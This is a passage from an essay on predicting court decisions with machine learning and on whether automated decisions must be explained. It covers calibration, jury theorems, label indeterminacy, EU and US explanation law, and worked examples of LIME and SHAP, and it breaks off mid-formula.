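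Extra information helped little with the cases that were hardest to predict. Lera and colleagues compared the full model with a simpler one that lacked the text of the filings, the outcomes of similar cases, and the records of judges and law firms. The two models disagreed on 3 per cent of the most predictable fifteenth of documents, and the full model was right in 90 per cent of those disagreements. They disagreed on 45 per cent of the least predictable fifteenth, and neither was right much more often than the other. The data can't show whether the law did not settle these cases or the parties knew things that were not in the record.

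### A probability for this case

Unlike the program in the invented example, this model indicates how hard each case is. We might therefore avoid the reference-class problem by using the model's value for Pr(*X* | *F*), the probability of decision *X* given the features *F* of this case, instead of its overall precision.

Bex and Prakken reject this. They argue that a model can give a high probability to a decision that the court doesn't take, and that it may over- or underestimate probabilities simply because that improves its classifications. This is true of many models, but researchers can check for it. A model is calibrated if outcomes it gives a 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The confident forecasts of wins and losses in the American study pass this kind of test, so the objection doesn't apply to every model.

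Two difficulties remain even with perfect calibration. A calibrated probability is still a frequency, though for the narrower class of cases that get the same score. If the judge has watched the main witness contradict himself and *F* doesn't include that, the probability leaves out something she knows.

The other difficulty is that the number may not be a decision probability. Suppose a model gives "violation" a probability of 60 per cent in each of 100 cases. In 60 of them every judge on the panel finds a violation, and in the other 40 none does. The model is perfectly calibrated, but in each case the chance that a judge drawn from the panel would find a violation is either 0 or 100 per cent. The judges agree in every case, so the uncertainty comes entirely from the model's failure to distinguish the 60 cases from the 40.

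*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's outputs with the votes of judges at the European Court of Human Rights. The model's F1 score was 69 on unanimous decisions and 54 on split ones. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme, cut the average calibration error from about 24 percentage points to 3. But the average distance between the model's output and the share of judges who voted to find a violation grew from 26 points to 37. Training the model on the vote shares themselves gave a distance of just under 26 points, hardly better than before scaling.

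Judges who have deliberated together don't quite fit Bex and Prakken's definition of arbitrary judges, and only 112 of the 1,575 test items had split votes. Still, the vote is the closest thing to a decision probability that courts publish, and the better-calibrated model's predictions were further from the votes.

### Eleven judges

If a program could tell a judge what most of her colleagues would decide, however, that would be some evidence of the right answer. Bex and Prakken accept that judges have always looked at their colleagues' decisions, and with good reason, but add that the majority can be mistaken. Using a forecast this way also supplies the kind of premise that was missing in the employee's case: judges are competent, so what most of them would decide is probably correct.

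The argument has a mathematical form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Let 11 judges decide a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*), for *k* from 6 to 11,

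where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from 11. The sum is about 0.92. With more judges it gets closer and closer to 1, so a single judge who disagrees with a large majority should suspect that she is the one who is wrong.

The result depends on both assumptions. If each judge is right 40 per cent of the time, as could happen if the whole profession shares a bad habit, the majority of 11 is right only about 25 per cent of the time. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time but they all make the same errors, the majority is also right only 70 per cent of the time.

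Judges' errors can also be partly shared. Suppose that one case in five has a misleading feature that fools every judge, and that in the rest each judge is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time. Each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7). But the majority is now right about 80 per cent of the time, and adding a thousand judges would not raise that figure, because the same fifth of the cases would fool them too.

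Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in tension. Judges, for example, study the same textbooks and follow the same appeal rulings. This makes each of them more likely to get the law right, but it also means they tend to make the same mistake when a textbook is wrong.

A predictor produces one output from patterns in past cases rather than polling 11 judges, so the majority argument supports it only where that output is good evidence of how most judges would decide this case. The confident forecasts in the American study come closest to meeting that condition. If a well-tested model gave the claimant a 95 per cent chance of losing and a judge was about to rule for the claimant, it would be sensible for her to reread the file, but she would then have to base her ruling on what she found there. Bex and Prakken say that judges should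 not use mere decision predictors at all in individual cases, which seems too strong for this situation. However, the forecast gives a judge very little help in hard cases, where she would most like it.

### When everyone follows the program

Bex and Prakken's other main argument, which they illustrated with moles, implies that a judge can't infer from a program's accuracy how often its output is legally right. For example, a program might match 80 of 100 rulings that each had two possible outcomes, when 90 of the rulings were correct in law. If the 10 wrong rulings are all among the 80 matches, the program's output is legally right in only 70 cases. If they are all among the 20 mismatches, it is right in 90, because its output differed from the court's ruling each time the court was wrong. The recorded outcomes are the same in both situations, so a lawyer would have to review the rulings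 to tell which one applied.

Bex and Prakken add that if every judge followed the program, it would become perfectly accurate, and people would come to treat the predicted decision as the legally correct one. The judges would also destroy the evidence that made the predictions worth consulting, since 11 judges who follow the same program provide no more evidence than one. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) points out that in common law countries such as England and the United States, a judge's decision creates a rule for later cases with similar facts, so a wrong prediction that a judge follows can become law.

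Supporters of predictors often promise more consistent courts. In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken argue that whether predictors can deliver this depends on what consistency means. If it means that different judges would decide the same case the same way, making them all follow one program guarantees it, but they would all repeat the program's mistakes. If it means that judges treat similar cases alike, predictions don't guarantee it. A text model may give the same output for "she filed before the deadline" and "she filed after the deadline", which differ by one word, or different outputs for two cases that any lawyer would call alike.

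Suppose research established that judges make fewer mistakes when they always follow a program than when they consider each case in full. Bex and Prakken concede that they would then see no reason in principle not to follow it, if the aim is to make as few errors as possible in the long run. A bank reasons this way about loans because it cares about its total losses, even if the method is unfair to an unusual customer. Bex and Prakken think that most legal procedures aim instead at justice in the individual case, and that choosing between the two aims is a matter of legal policy.

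The two aims are closer than the comparison with a bank suggests. A bank's profits can conflict with a customer's interests, but a litigant with a good case also wants the court to make fewer mistakes. She may still object to a ruling that ignores the particulars of her case. The practical obstacle is more serious, because researchers can't show that a program reduces errors without a way to identify correct rulings that doesn't rely only on what courts decided.

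### Outcomes that could have been different

Some recorded outcomes are doubtful even as a record of what a court would decide. In the tribunal data, a settled claim counts as a loss, although nobody knows how the tribunal would have ruled on it. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, use the term label indeterminacy for cases like this, where someone settled or chose not to appeal and nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. They distinguish it from legal indeterminacy, the much older idea that the law sometimes does not determine a single answer. If the parties settle before a ruling, a claim can have a clear answer in law and still have an indeterminate label.

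Steging and Zbiegień used fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges decides most cases, and a Grand Chamber of 17 rehears a few. They treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as correct, which left 5,902 Chamber cases that the Grand Chamber might have decided differently. They tried nine ways of handling these cases in training. One kept the Chamber's ruling as the label, another dropped all Chamber cases, a third recorded a violation if at least one of the seven judges had voted for it, and a fourth used only the unanimous decisions.

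The treatment of split votes made a large difference to the models' output. For one ordinary Chamber case, the average output was 0.93 when the models were trained to count a single vote for a violation as a violation, and 0.02 when they were trained only on unanimous cases. The researchers read the case and found no clear reason for the gap. Models trained on the Chamber's rulings, as is usual, did no better than chance at predicting the Grand Chamber's.

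That last result comes from only 34 test cases, and the researchers admit that some of the nine methods make implausible assumptions about law. A careful designer would choose among fewer options, so the outputs would probably vary less. But no data could show her which option was right, since the missing decisions don't exist. A judge who sees "0.93" on a screen can't tell that a different choice of labels might have made it 0.02.

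### Predicting without understanding

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) make a broader criticism in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, a response to a widely publicised 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and three co-workers that reported 79 per cent accuracy in predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The title refers to the psychology of B. F. Skinner, which they describe as treating thought as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. Someone with records of 10,000 storm clouds might predict where the next one will go without knowing any physics. In their view, the new programs treat judges the same way, and legal arguments no longer matter.

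The program in the 2016 study used the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words, without regard to grammar. In cases about private and family life, its most predictive group of words included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". Aletras had suggested that such programs could help the court decide which applications to deal with first. Pasquale and Cashwell object that a program used this way might put sons ahead of daughters and Russians ahead of Poles, and deny people a hearing on the merits of their own case. The study also left out applications that the court rejected as inadmissible, which are the overwhelming majority. A program for sorting new applications would therefore mostly handle a kind of case missing from its training data.

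Another of their arguments is weaker. They suggest that with enough data about the judges' breakfasts and shirt buttons, a computer could match the program's accuracy by coincidence. But a coincidental correlation in the training data will usually disappear in the test set. Their objection is stronger when the correlation is real. If judges did rule differently after a large breakfast, a model could use that to predict their decisions very well, but breakfast would still be no reason to reject a claim.

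### Litigants and researchers

These arguments concern judges, and Bex and Prakken accept that other people can use the same forecasts. The dismissed employee doesn't need a forecast to rest on legal reasons or to be very accurate. A company that is often in court will save money if a program's estimates are slightly better than those of the staff member who used to make them. Human estimates are not hard to improve on, since Lera and colleagues cite research showing that litigants and their lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases.

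The reference-class problem affects the employee too, because she and her adviser know things about the dispute that the program doesn't. She also has only one claim, while the company has hundreds, so errors in the forecasts can average out. Prakken says that forecasts for litigants may be useful if a stable set of features can describe the area of law, there is enough data, and the system can hold a dialogue with the user. Whether or not she sues, the employee has to act on some estimate of how the court would rule, but a judge doesn't need to estimate her own ruling.

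Pasquale and Cashwell expect richer litigants to buy the best programs and gain a further advantage over poorer ones. They propose that courts consider rules to give all parties access to the technology. They also propose requiring anyone who uses it during litigation to tell the judge and the other side.

Researchers can use predictors to study judges. In Zambrano's work on French custody rulings, models trained on one judge's rulings predicted other judges' rulings poorly. That would be a serious fault in a program for advising judges, but it is useful to a court that wants to know whether outcomes depend on who hears the case. But Pasquale and Cashwell warn that lawyers who buy a program that has picked up judges' bias may stop taking good cases from the people whom judges treat unfairly.

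Besides predicting who will win, courts could forecast how long a case will take, which Bex and Prakken suggest as a way to help with scheduling. Lera and colleagues found that the longest cases were already harder to predict when the first document arrived, so an uncertain forecast might mean that a court should set aside more time.

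## Must a decision be explained if the system is accurate and well tested?

A judge can put a forecast aside and decide the case herself, but many organisations act directly on a model's output. A bank may refuse a loan because of a score, and a hospital may let a model determine which patients wait longest. People disadvantaged by these decisions will want to know the reasons for them. If tests show that the model makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced, the organisation may reply that this is all they need to know.

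### Drugs without a known mechanism

Medicine offers good support for the view that an accurate, well-tested system doesn't have to explain its decisions. Paracetamol has relieved pain for decades, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism. The philosopher Alex John London argues that medical algorithms should be treated the same way as such drugs. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, presents London's argument as a choice between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that has proved to work better, though nobody knows why. Most patients would want the one that works better.

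A plausible explanation can also be false. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes. They believed the cancer spread steadily outwards from the tumour, and that cutting away more tissue would therefore stop it coming back. Trials eventually showed that women survived just as long after smaller operations.

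Insisting on a readable model can do harm. Suppose a black box misses 20 cancers in 10,000 scans and a readable model misses 30. A hospital that chooses the readable model will miss ten more cancers for every 10,000 scans. Some writers have called this kind of preference a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against that charge. One possible defence is that a scan result helps a patient only if her doctor responds to it properly. The model that misses fewer cancers on its own may not save more lives if doctors can't tell when to doubt it.

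The comparison with drugs also depends on what "well tested" means. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to randomly chosen patients and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients. Most tests of a model only compare its output with recorded outcomes. The pneumonia network would have passed such a test, even though sending asthma patients home on its advice could have killed some of them. Paracetamol is therefore a good precedent only for a system that researchers have tested in actual use.

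Lazar accepts that a patient may prefer the unexplained treatment, but he denies that this generalises. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get well. These conditions often don't hold when governments and companies use algorithms to control people. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts another arrest, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have been arrested if released.

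Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that even in medicine, trust depends on more than trial results. People take an approved drug partly because they trust the agency that approved it. If they believed the agency didn't care about their safety, its approval would reassure hardly anyone.

### The decision or the decider?

Microsoft, Google and many other organisations have endorsed some version of the principle that artificial intelligence must be explicable. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that the requirement should apply to particular decisions rather than to the systems that make them. We don't expect people to explain every decision they make, only those that could do serious harm, and the same standard should apply to machines. It would be wrong, for example, to refuse someone a loan without an explanation. Meteorologists might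 learn something from an explanation of a weather model's forecast, but it isn't wrong for them to use the forecast without one.

Robbins thinks that no machine learning system should make a decision that requires an explanation, however well it has been tested. In his view, an explanation is useful because it lets people accept a decision, or challenge or overrule it if, for example, it depended on skin colour. People can do this only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. But then, he argues, they can write the rules themselves and have no need for machine learning.

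Babic and colleagues agree that the decision is what needs defending, but they reject this last step. A law school might agree that only college grades and an admission test should count, without knowing how to combine them to find the most talented students. A model can learn the best combination from data. This answers Robbins but gives little support for using black boxes, since a model with two acceptable inputs can easily be readable. The difficult cases involve scans or free text, where nobody can list the acceptable features in advance.

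Other critics doubt that anyone could supply a useful explanation. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that explanations that serve people's purposes require information that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. It recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

*Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals* illustrates the difficulty with a system that recommended songs to users of KKBOX, an Asian streaming service. Its developers increased the number of features roughly tenfold, to 185, by calculating new ones such as the number of songs per listening session, and some of these turned out to be very important. The system then took a weighted average of the predictions of five algorithms, and the resulting model contained a forest of more than 1,000 decision trees. Explaining to a user why it had recommended one song rather than another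 would mean referring to quantities that were not in the original data.

The article nevertheless rejects the idea that people need no explanation because they wouldn't understand it. Most airline passengers don't know how a processor works, but they still have a right to find out whether a faulty one caused a crash. The article proposes that operators of automated decision systems keep logs and that experts certify each system after testing whether it is correct and fair.

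Certifying a model would be roughly like approving a drug. The certificate might show, for example, that a bank's model wrongly refuses only 2 per cent of good applicants. But a refused applicant can't tell from the certificate whether her own refusal was a mistake.

### Are people any easier to understand?

Demanding an explanation from a machine may be a double standard. In 2019 John Zerilli and three co-authors argued that people's decisions are no more transparent than those of algorithms, because people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

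Experiments on "choice blindness" support the claim about people. Researchers showed participants two photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. They then used sleight of hand to give each participant the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

In a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that machines can meet the standard we apply to people. A judge may explain a light sentence by saying that she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. We don't ask her to describe what her brain cells were doing. Zerilli thinks a similar account of a model, in terms of something like beliefs and goals, will often be enough to assess whether its decision is justified, as long as the account also tracks how the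 model behaves.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that people who state a reason also commit themselves to it. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has an incentive to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. Even if she made up the reason at first, it can become one that she uses.

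Follow-up experiments on choice blindness give some support to this. When participants saw the same photographs again, those the researchers had tricked chose the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In a study of political opinions, many people accepted false feedback about which policy they had supported. The change in their opinions was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

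A program that explains a black box has no such influence on it. Suppose that age and ethnicity are correlated in a set of criminal records, and that a model uses ethnicity to predict who will reoffend. The explanation program may report that the model used age. This account is false and will remain so until a programmer notices. Because of the correlation, though, it will often predict the model's output correctly, so it could pass a test of how well it tracks the model even though it omits ethnicity. A parole officer who gave age as her reason might be just as wrong about her own reasoning, but she could try to decide by age from then on.

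Peters adds that designers would have little reason to let the explanation program control the model. They chose the black box because it was accurate, and making it follow a simpler account would probably reduce its accuracy. (A language model that states its own reasons raises different questions, because the same system produces both the reasons and the answer.)

Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, and his evidence is mostly indirect. He infers that people usually act in line with their stated reasons because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But a rejected applicant rarely sees the recruiter's other decisions, so she would not know if they were inconsistent. Peters also says he knows of no study comparing how well people's explanations and explanation programs predict later decisions. Finally, his mechanism affects only future decisions.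 An applicant whom the recruiter rejected for some other reason gains nothing if experience becomes the recruiter's real criterion next month.

An organisation can also make a kind of commitment that an explanation program can't. If a bank tells people it refuses loans because of existing debts, a regulator could test the bank's model and order the bank to retrain it if postcodes matter more. Peters compares a single person with a single system, so the comparison doesn't cover this arrangement.

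Peters also doesn't think that trust always requires full transparency. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) discusses Inkeri Koskinen's objection that, when scientists use AI to classify data, nothing guarantees that the system used all the relevant features and no others. He answers that nothing guarantees this for human scientists either, since irrelevant features can influence them unconsciously, yet it can be rational to trust them. This is consistent with his earlier paper, because two sources can both be opaque to different degrees.

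Lazar's answer to the double-standard argument relies less on psychology. An official can say what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her to decide, without knowing her own deepest motives. Others can check most of this against documents. He thinks organisations could provide the same kind of information about their algorithms.

Even if a person and a model were equally opaque, the model could do more damage because it affects more people. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program whose workings are secret and which American courts use when deciding whether to detain people before trial. If the head of the company that sells it told the engineers to change its definition of fairness, that could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, whereas a judge with odd motives affects only the people who appear in her court.

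### Contesting, planning and holding power to account

Suppose a clerk types an applicant's annual income as £2,400 instead of £24,000, and the bank refuses her application because its model gives her a very low score. The model may be working just as it did in the tests. The bank can truthfully tell her that the model is 98 per cent accurate, but this won't help her find the error. If the bank tells her that low income was the main cause of the refusal, she can ask what income it has on file.

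In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases an individual right to explanation on people's interest in informed self-advocacy. By this she means the ability to look after one's own interests when dealing with schools, employers and public offices that have power over one's life. People need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and to know afterwards how the institution applied them so that they can object to mistakes.

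When people know the rules, some will change whatever the model measures without becoming better borrowers or employees. This is a reason to keep some details secret, such as the exact threshold in a fraud check, but a much weaker reason to refuse to tell an applicant that her recorded income was too low.

Lazar thinks that organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. He judges power over other people by whether it is used for good ends, through proper procedures, and by someone with the right to use it. Good results satisfy only the first condition. The subjects of a wise and kind dictator would still have a reason to remove him.

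Citizens need some information about how officials make decisions to know whether those officials follow proper procedures and have authority. Lazar imagines a town that wants 100 special constables to stop people dropping litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies only those picked, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. She may be a constable, but she can't prove it. In Lazar's view, the town has failed to give her any authority over you, because nobody else can tell that she was picked.

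A real example is Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent people debt notices for welfare payments they had supposedly received in error. It spread a person's yearly income evenly across all 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. The system would treat her as having earned $500 in each fortnight, including those when she had correctly reported no income. A class action exposed the averaging rule, which the government had no legal right to use.

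Robodebt supports Lazar's claim that citizens need to know which rules an official system applies. It is less relevant to neural networks, because the obstacle was secrecy, and income averaging is a simple rule that anyone can understand once they hear about it.

Lazar requires that a reasonably competent citizen be able to find out whether the organisation is using its power properly, but not that they understand all the technical details of its model. This usually means looking at the whole system rather than each decision. Much of the information he asks for is available even for a black box: the training data, the people responsible, and whether the output changes when only a person's race is changed. He notes that this last test can miss discrimination, since a model can use other features as proxies for race.

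But he also wants evidence that a system relies on features that matter to the decision, and this is hard to provide for a black box. He compares a society governed by unintelligible models to a person who follows an astrologer's advice in everything and happens to do well. Someone who made the same choices and understood why they were right would have more control over her life. The comparison is weaker for a model that has passed good tests, because the astrologer's client was just lucky. A person who follows a reliable doctor's advice without understanding it does not seem to have lost control of her life, especially if she chose the doctor and can leave.

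### Justified without being explained

Babic and colleagues think that the demand for explanations confuses motivating reasons (for a model, whatever caused the output) with normative ones. They argue that post hoc explanation methods fail to provide motivating reasons and were never designed to provide normative ones. They propose that people can trust a model without an explanation if it is reliable and justifiable, meaning that there is an acceptable ethical defence of how its use distributes expected benefits and harms.

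One example is a model that predicts when a patient will die. Even if a doctor could explain exactly how the model reached its prediction, the explanation would not settle whether she should tell the patient. That depends on what his dignity requires and whether he wants to know.

The same paper uses an invented example to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't always lead people to trust it. A simple, transparent program manages a queue for donated organs. It weighs the right medical factors correctly, but it also reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who reads the program will see this rule and stop trusting it.

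The example shows that transparency is not enough for trust, but also that it is valuable, because reading the program reveals the rule. Suppose the program were a black box, half of all patients normally received an organ, and 20 in every 1,000 drove red sports cars. About 10 of those 20 would receive an organ without the rule and about 9 with it, a difference nobody would notice. An auditor would need records of nearly 800 such drivers, and so about 40,000 patients, to have a good chance of detecting it. She would also have to think of checking red sports cars. Testing outcomes works much better for large groups that people already worry about than for arbitrary rules that nobody suspects.

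Babic and colleagues also compare their proposal to an appeal. When an American appeals court reviews a trial judge's ruling, it considers the reasons in her written opinion and does not try to discover what actually motivated her. (Evidence of a bribe would be an exception.) The court can find the ruling sound even if it suspects that she favours the police.

However, American courts are stricter with government agencies. Under *SEC v. Chenery*, a Supreme Court decision from 1943, a court may uphold an agency's discretionary decision only on the grounds the agency relied on, even if its lawyers later think of better ones. The rule exists partly because it is easy to invent a respectable defence for a decision made on other grounds. A model's refusal of welfare benefits looks more like an agency's decision than a trial judge's, but a black box produces no statement of grounds, so somebody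 has to write the justification afterwards.

### Tom's place in the queue

The paper's main test case is another invented queue, for kidneys. A model ranks 100 patients. Fifty are Black, healthy and aged 21 to 30, and the other 50 are white, in poor health and aged 51 to 60. The model places all the white patients ahead of the Black patients. Tom, who is Black, is in position 57 and asks why.

To justify a patient's place in the queue for a kidney, Babic and colleagues would compare how much each patient needs one, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years of life it would give. They would also insist that race must never count, whatever the consequences. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify a queue of 100 patients with all 50 white patients at the front. The hospital might say that it chose the order at random, and they leave open whether a fair procedure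 could excuse such an unequal result. But a random draw could distribute the white patients among the 100 places in about 10²⁹ equally likely ways, and only one puts them all at the front, so nobody should believe that the order was random without good records of the draw.

A more ordinary queue tests the proposal better. Suppose the hospital's policy is to rank patients by need and expected benefit, and audits show that the model follows it well, with no sign of racial bias. Tom is still in position 57. The hospital sends him the policy and the audits. He can accept all of it and still wonder whether the laboratory mixed up his blood sample. If the model ranks one patient in 100 far too low, the hospital will send that patient the same documents as the other 99.

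So an overall justification supports the hospital's use of the model, but it doesn't show whether Tom's own position is right. To justify his position, the hospital has to give a reason specific to him, such as that his need is less urgent than that of the patients ahead of him. Doctors could check this by assessing him and some of the patients near him without using the model. If they also put him at about 57, the hospital can justify his position without explaining how the model reached it. If they put him at 20 instead, the hospital should move him. It will also want to know what caused the mistake, because the model may have misplaced other patients in the same way.

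This brings back Robbins's objection, since doctors who can rank patients by agreed criteria could have done so without the model. A partial answer is that the doctors would need to review only the patients who ask. Babic and colleagues similarly suggest that, for moderately important decisions, people could apply for a justification but would not receive one automatically. They think a person might have a right to one for decisions about scarce resources such as medical care, but they would not expect one for each prediction in high-speed financial trading.

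Their own example of a flu outbreak shows another limit. A hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as white patients. The policy may still be acceptable if the white patients really are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital's methods fail to detect illness in Black patients. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, so the hospital can't tell whether the disparity is justified until it finds out what caused it. It needs part of an explanation for this, though it may not need to understand every weight in a model.

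### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes without human involvement if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals* describes how some scholars therefore denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

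The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of this dispute. In December 2023, it decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA claimed it had not made a decision.

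In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation. The court suggested that it might help to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data, although such counterfactual explanations have weaknesses. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

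Article 15 thus requires the company to give causes, namely which data it used and how they led to the result, but not to show that the result was right. Reasons matter under Article 22, which lets a person contest a decision based on a contract or consent and have a human intervene. The reviewer then has to consider whether the decision was correct.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which a human has the final say. The organisation must explain the system's role and give the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role means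 explaining part of what caused the decision. The main elements should include the considerations the organisation relied on, so the article seems to require reasons as well, but it doesn't explicitly require them to be good ones.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 depends on the same category of systems, so it may have little practical effect before then.

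Since the 1970s, long before machine learning was common in banking, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

The law calls them reasons, but they are causes in the sense used here. Under the official commentary on the regulation, they must be the factors the lender actually considered or scored. In one of its examples, a scoring system counts the age of the applicant's car against her. The lender must tell her so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan, but it need not explain the connection. The same law also forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or religion, among other things.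 A notice that mentions an old car may therefore help her find out whether the lender broke those rules, but she can't reject the car's age as a bad reason merely because it seems irrelevant to her.

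## What do feature scores and counterfactuals explain?

A lender can read the main causes of a refusal from a simple scorecard, but usually needs a post hoc method to explain a refusal from a black box. LIME and SHAP are the leading methods for scoring each feature. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the case that would have changed the output.

It is hard to check these methods on a real black box, because nobody knows what a correct explanation of its output would be. It is easier with a model that is simple enough to read. Suppose a model scores dismissal claims using three facts, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false. *A* is "the employer held no hearing", *B* is "the employee had long service" and *C* is "the employee has a lawyer". The score is

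0.2 + 0.5*AB* + 0.1*C*,

and the output is "win" if the score is at least 0.5. There are only eight possible cases:

| | No lawyer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing held, short service | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hearing held, long service | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| No hearing, short service | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| No hearing, long service | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The term 0.5*AB* is an interaction, so a missing hearing adds 0.5 only if the employee had long service. This makes some legal sense, since British law generally protects employees from unfair dismissal only after a qualifying period. Ruth, an invented claimant, has all three facts on her side, so her score is 0.8 and the output is "win".

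### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It starts by describing the case in terms a person can understand, such as which words a text contains. It then makes many copies of the case with some of these features removed at random, runs the black box on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Finally, it fits a simple model *g* to the black box's outputs by minimising

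Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*),

where *f*(*z*) is the black box's output for copy *z*, π(*z*) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted sum for *g* and set the penalty so that it can contain only a few features. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

For Ruth's claim, we can use all eight cases instead of a random sample. If they all count equally, the best fit is

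0.075 + 0.25*A* + 0.25*B* + 0.1*C*.

This gives Ruth 0.675 instead of 0.8. It is wrong by 0.125 in all eight cases, although it always falls on the correct side of 0.5. The weight of 0.25 for a missing hearing is the average of its two real effects, 0.5 and 0, so it doesn't match the effect for any employee.

LIME is meant to give closer cases more weight, and this helps. If a copy's weight halves with each fact removed, the weights for *A* and *B* rise to 0.33 and Ruth's fitted score rises to 0.74. If a copy's weight falls to a tenth each time, the weights for *A* and *B* rise to 0.45 and the fitted score to 0.80. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the weights for *A* and *B* approach 0.5, which is correct for Ruth as long as only one fact changes. But if we remove both, the formula subtracts 0.5 twice and predicts a score of −0.2, when the real score is 0.3. The explanation therefore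 depends on how fast the analyst chooses to make the copies' weights fall.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is far from linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The equally weighted fit accounts for about 68 per cent of the variation in the eight scores. Ruth could tell from that figure that the explanation leaves something out, but not that the missing part is an interaction.

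Even a rough explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages in an online discussion group about Christianity from those in one about atheism. It was 94 per cent accurate on messages kept out of training. LIME's explanation of one output gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were from the atheism group. A reader could spot this shortcut from the highlighted words without knowing their exact weights, but not from the accuracy figure.

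### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's settings were rules of thumb. Their method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. Babic and colleagues illustrate the formula with a shared taxi. Alice has a better customer rating than Bob, so she gets a lower fare. If she orders the taxi, it costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob orders it, it costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Each person pays the average of what they add in the two cases, which is $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob. These shares add up to the $20 fare.

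SHAP treats the features as passengers and the model's score as the fare. Let *v*(*S*) be the score when we know only the features in the set *S*. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

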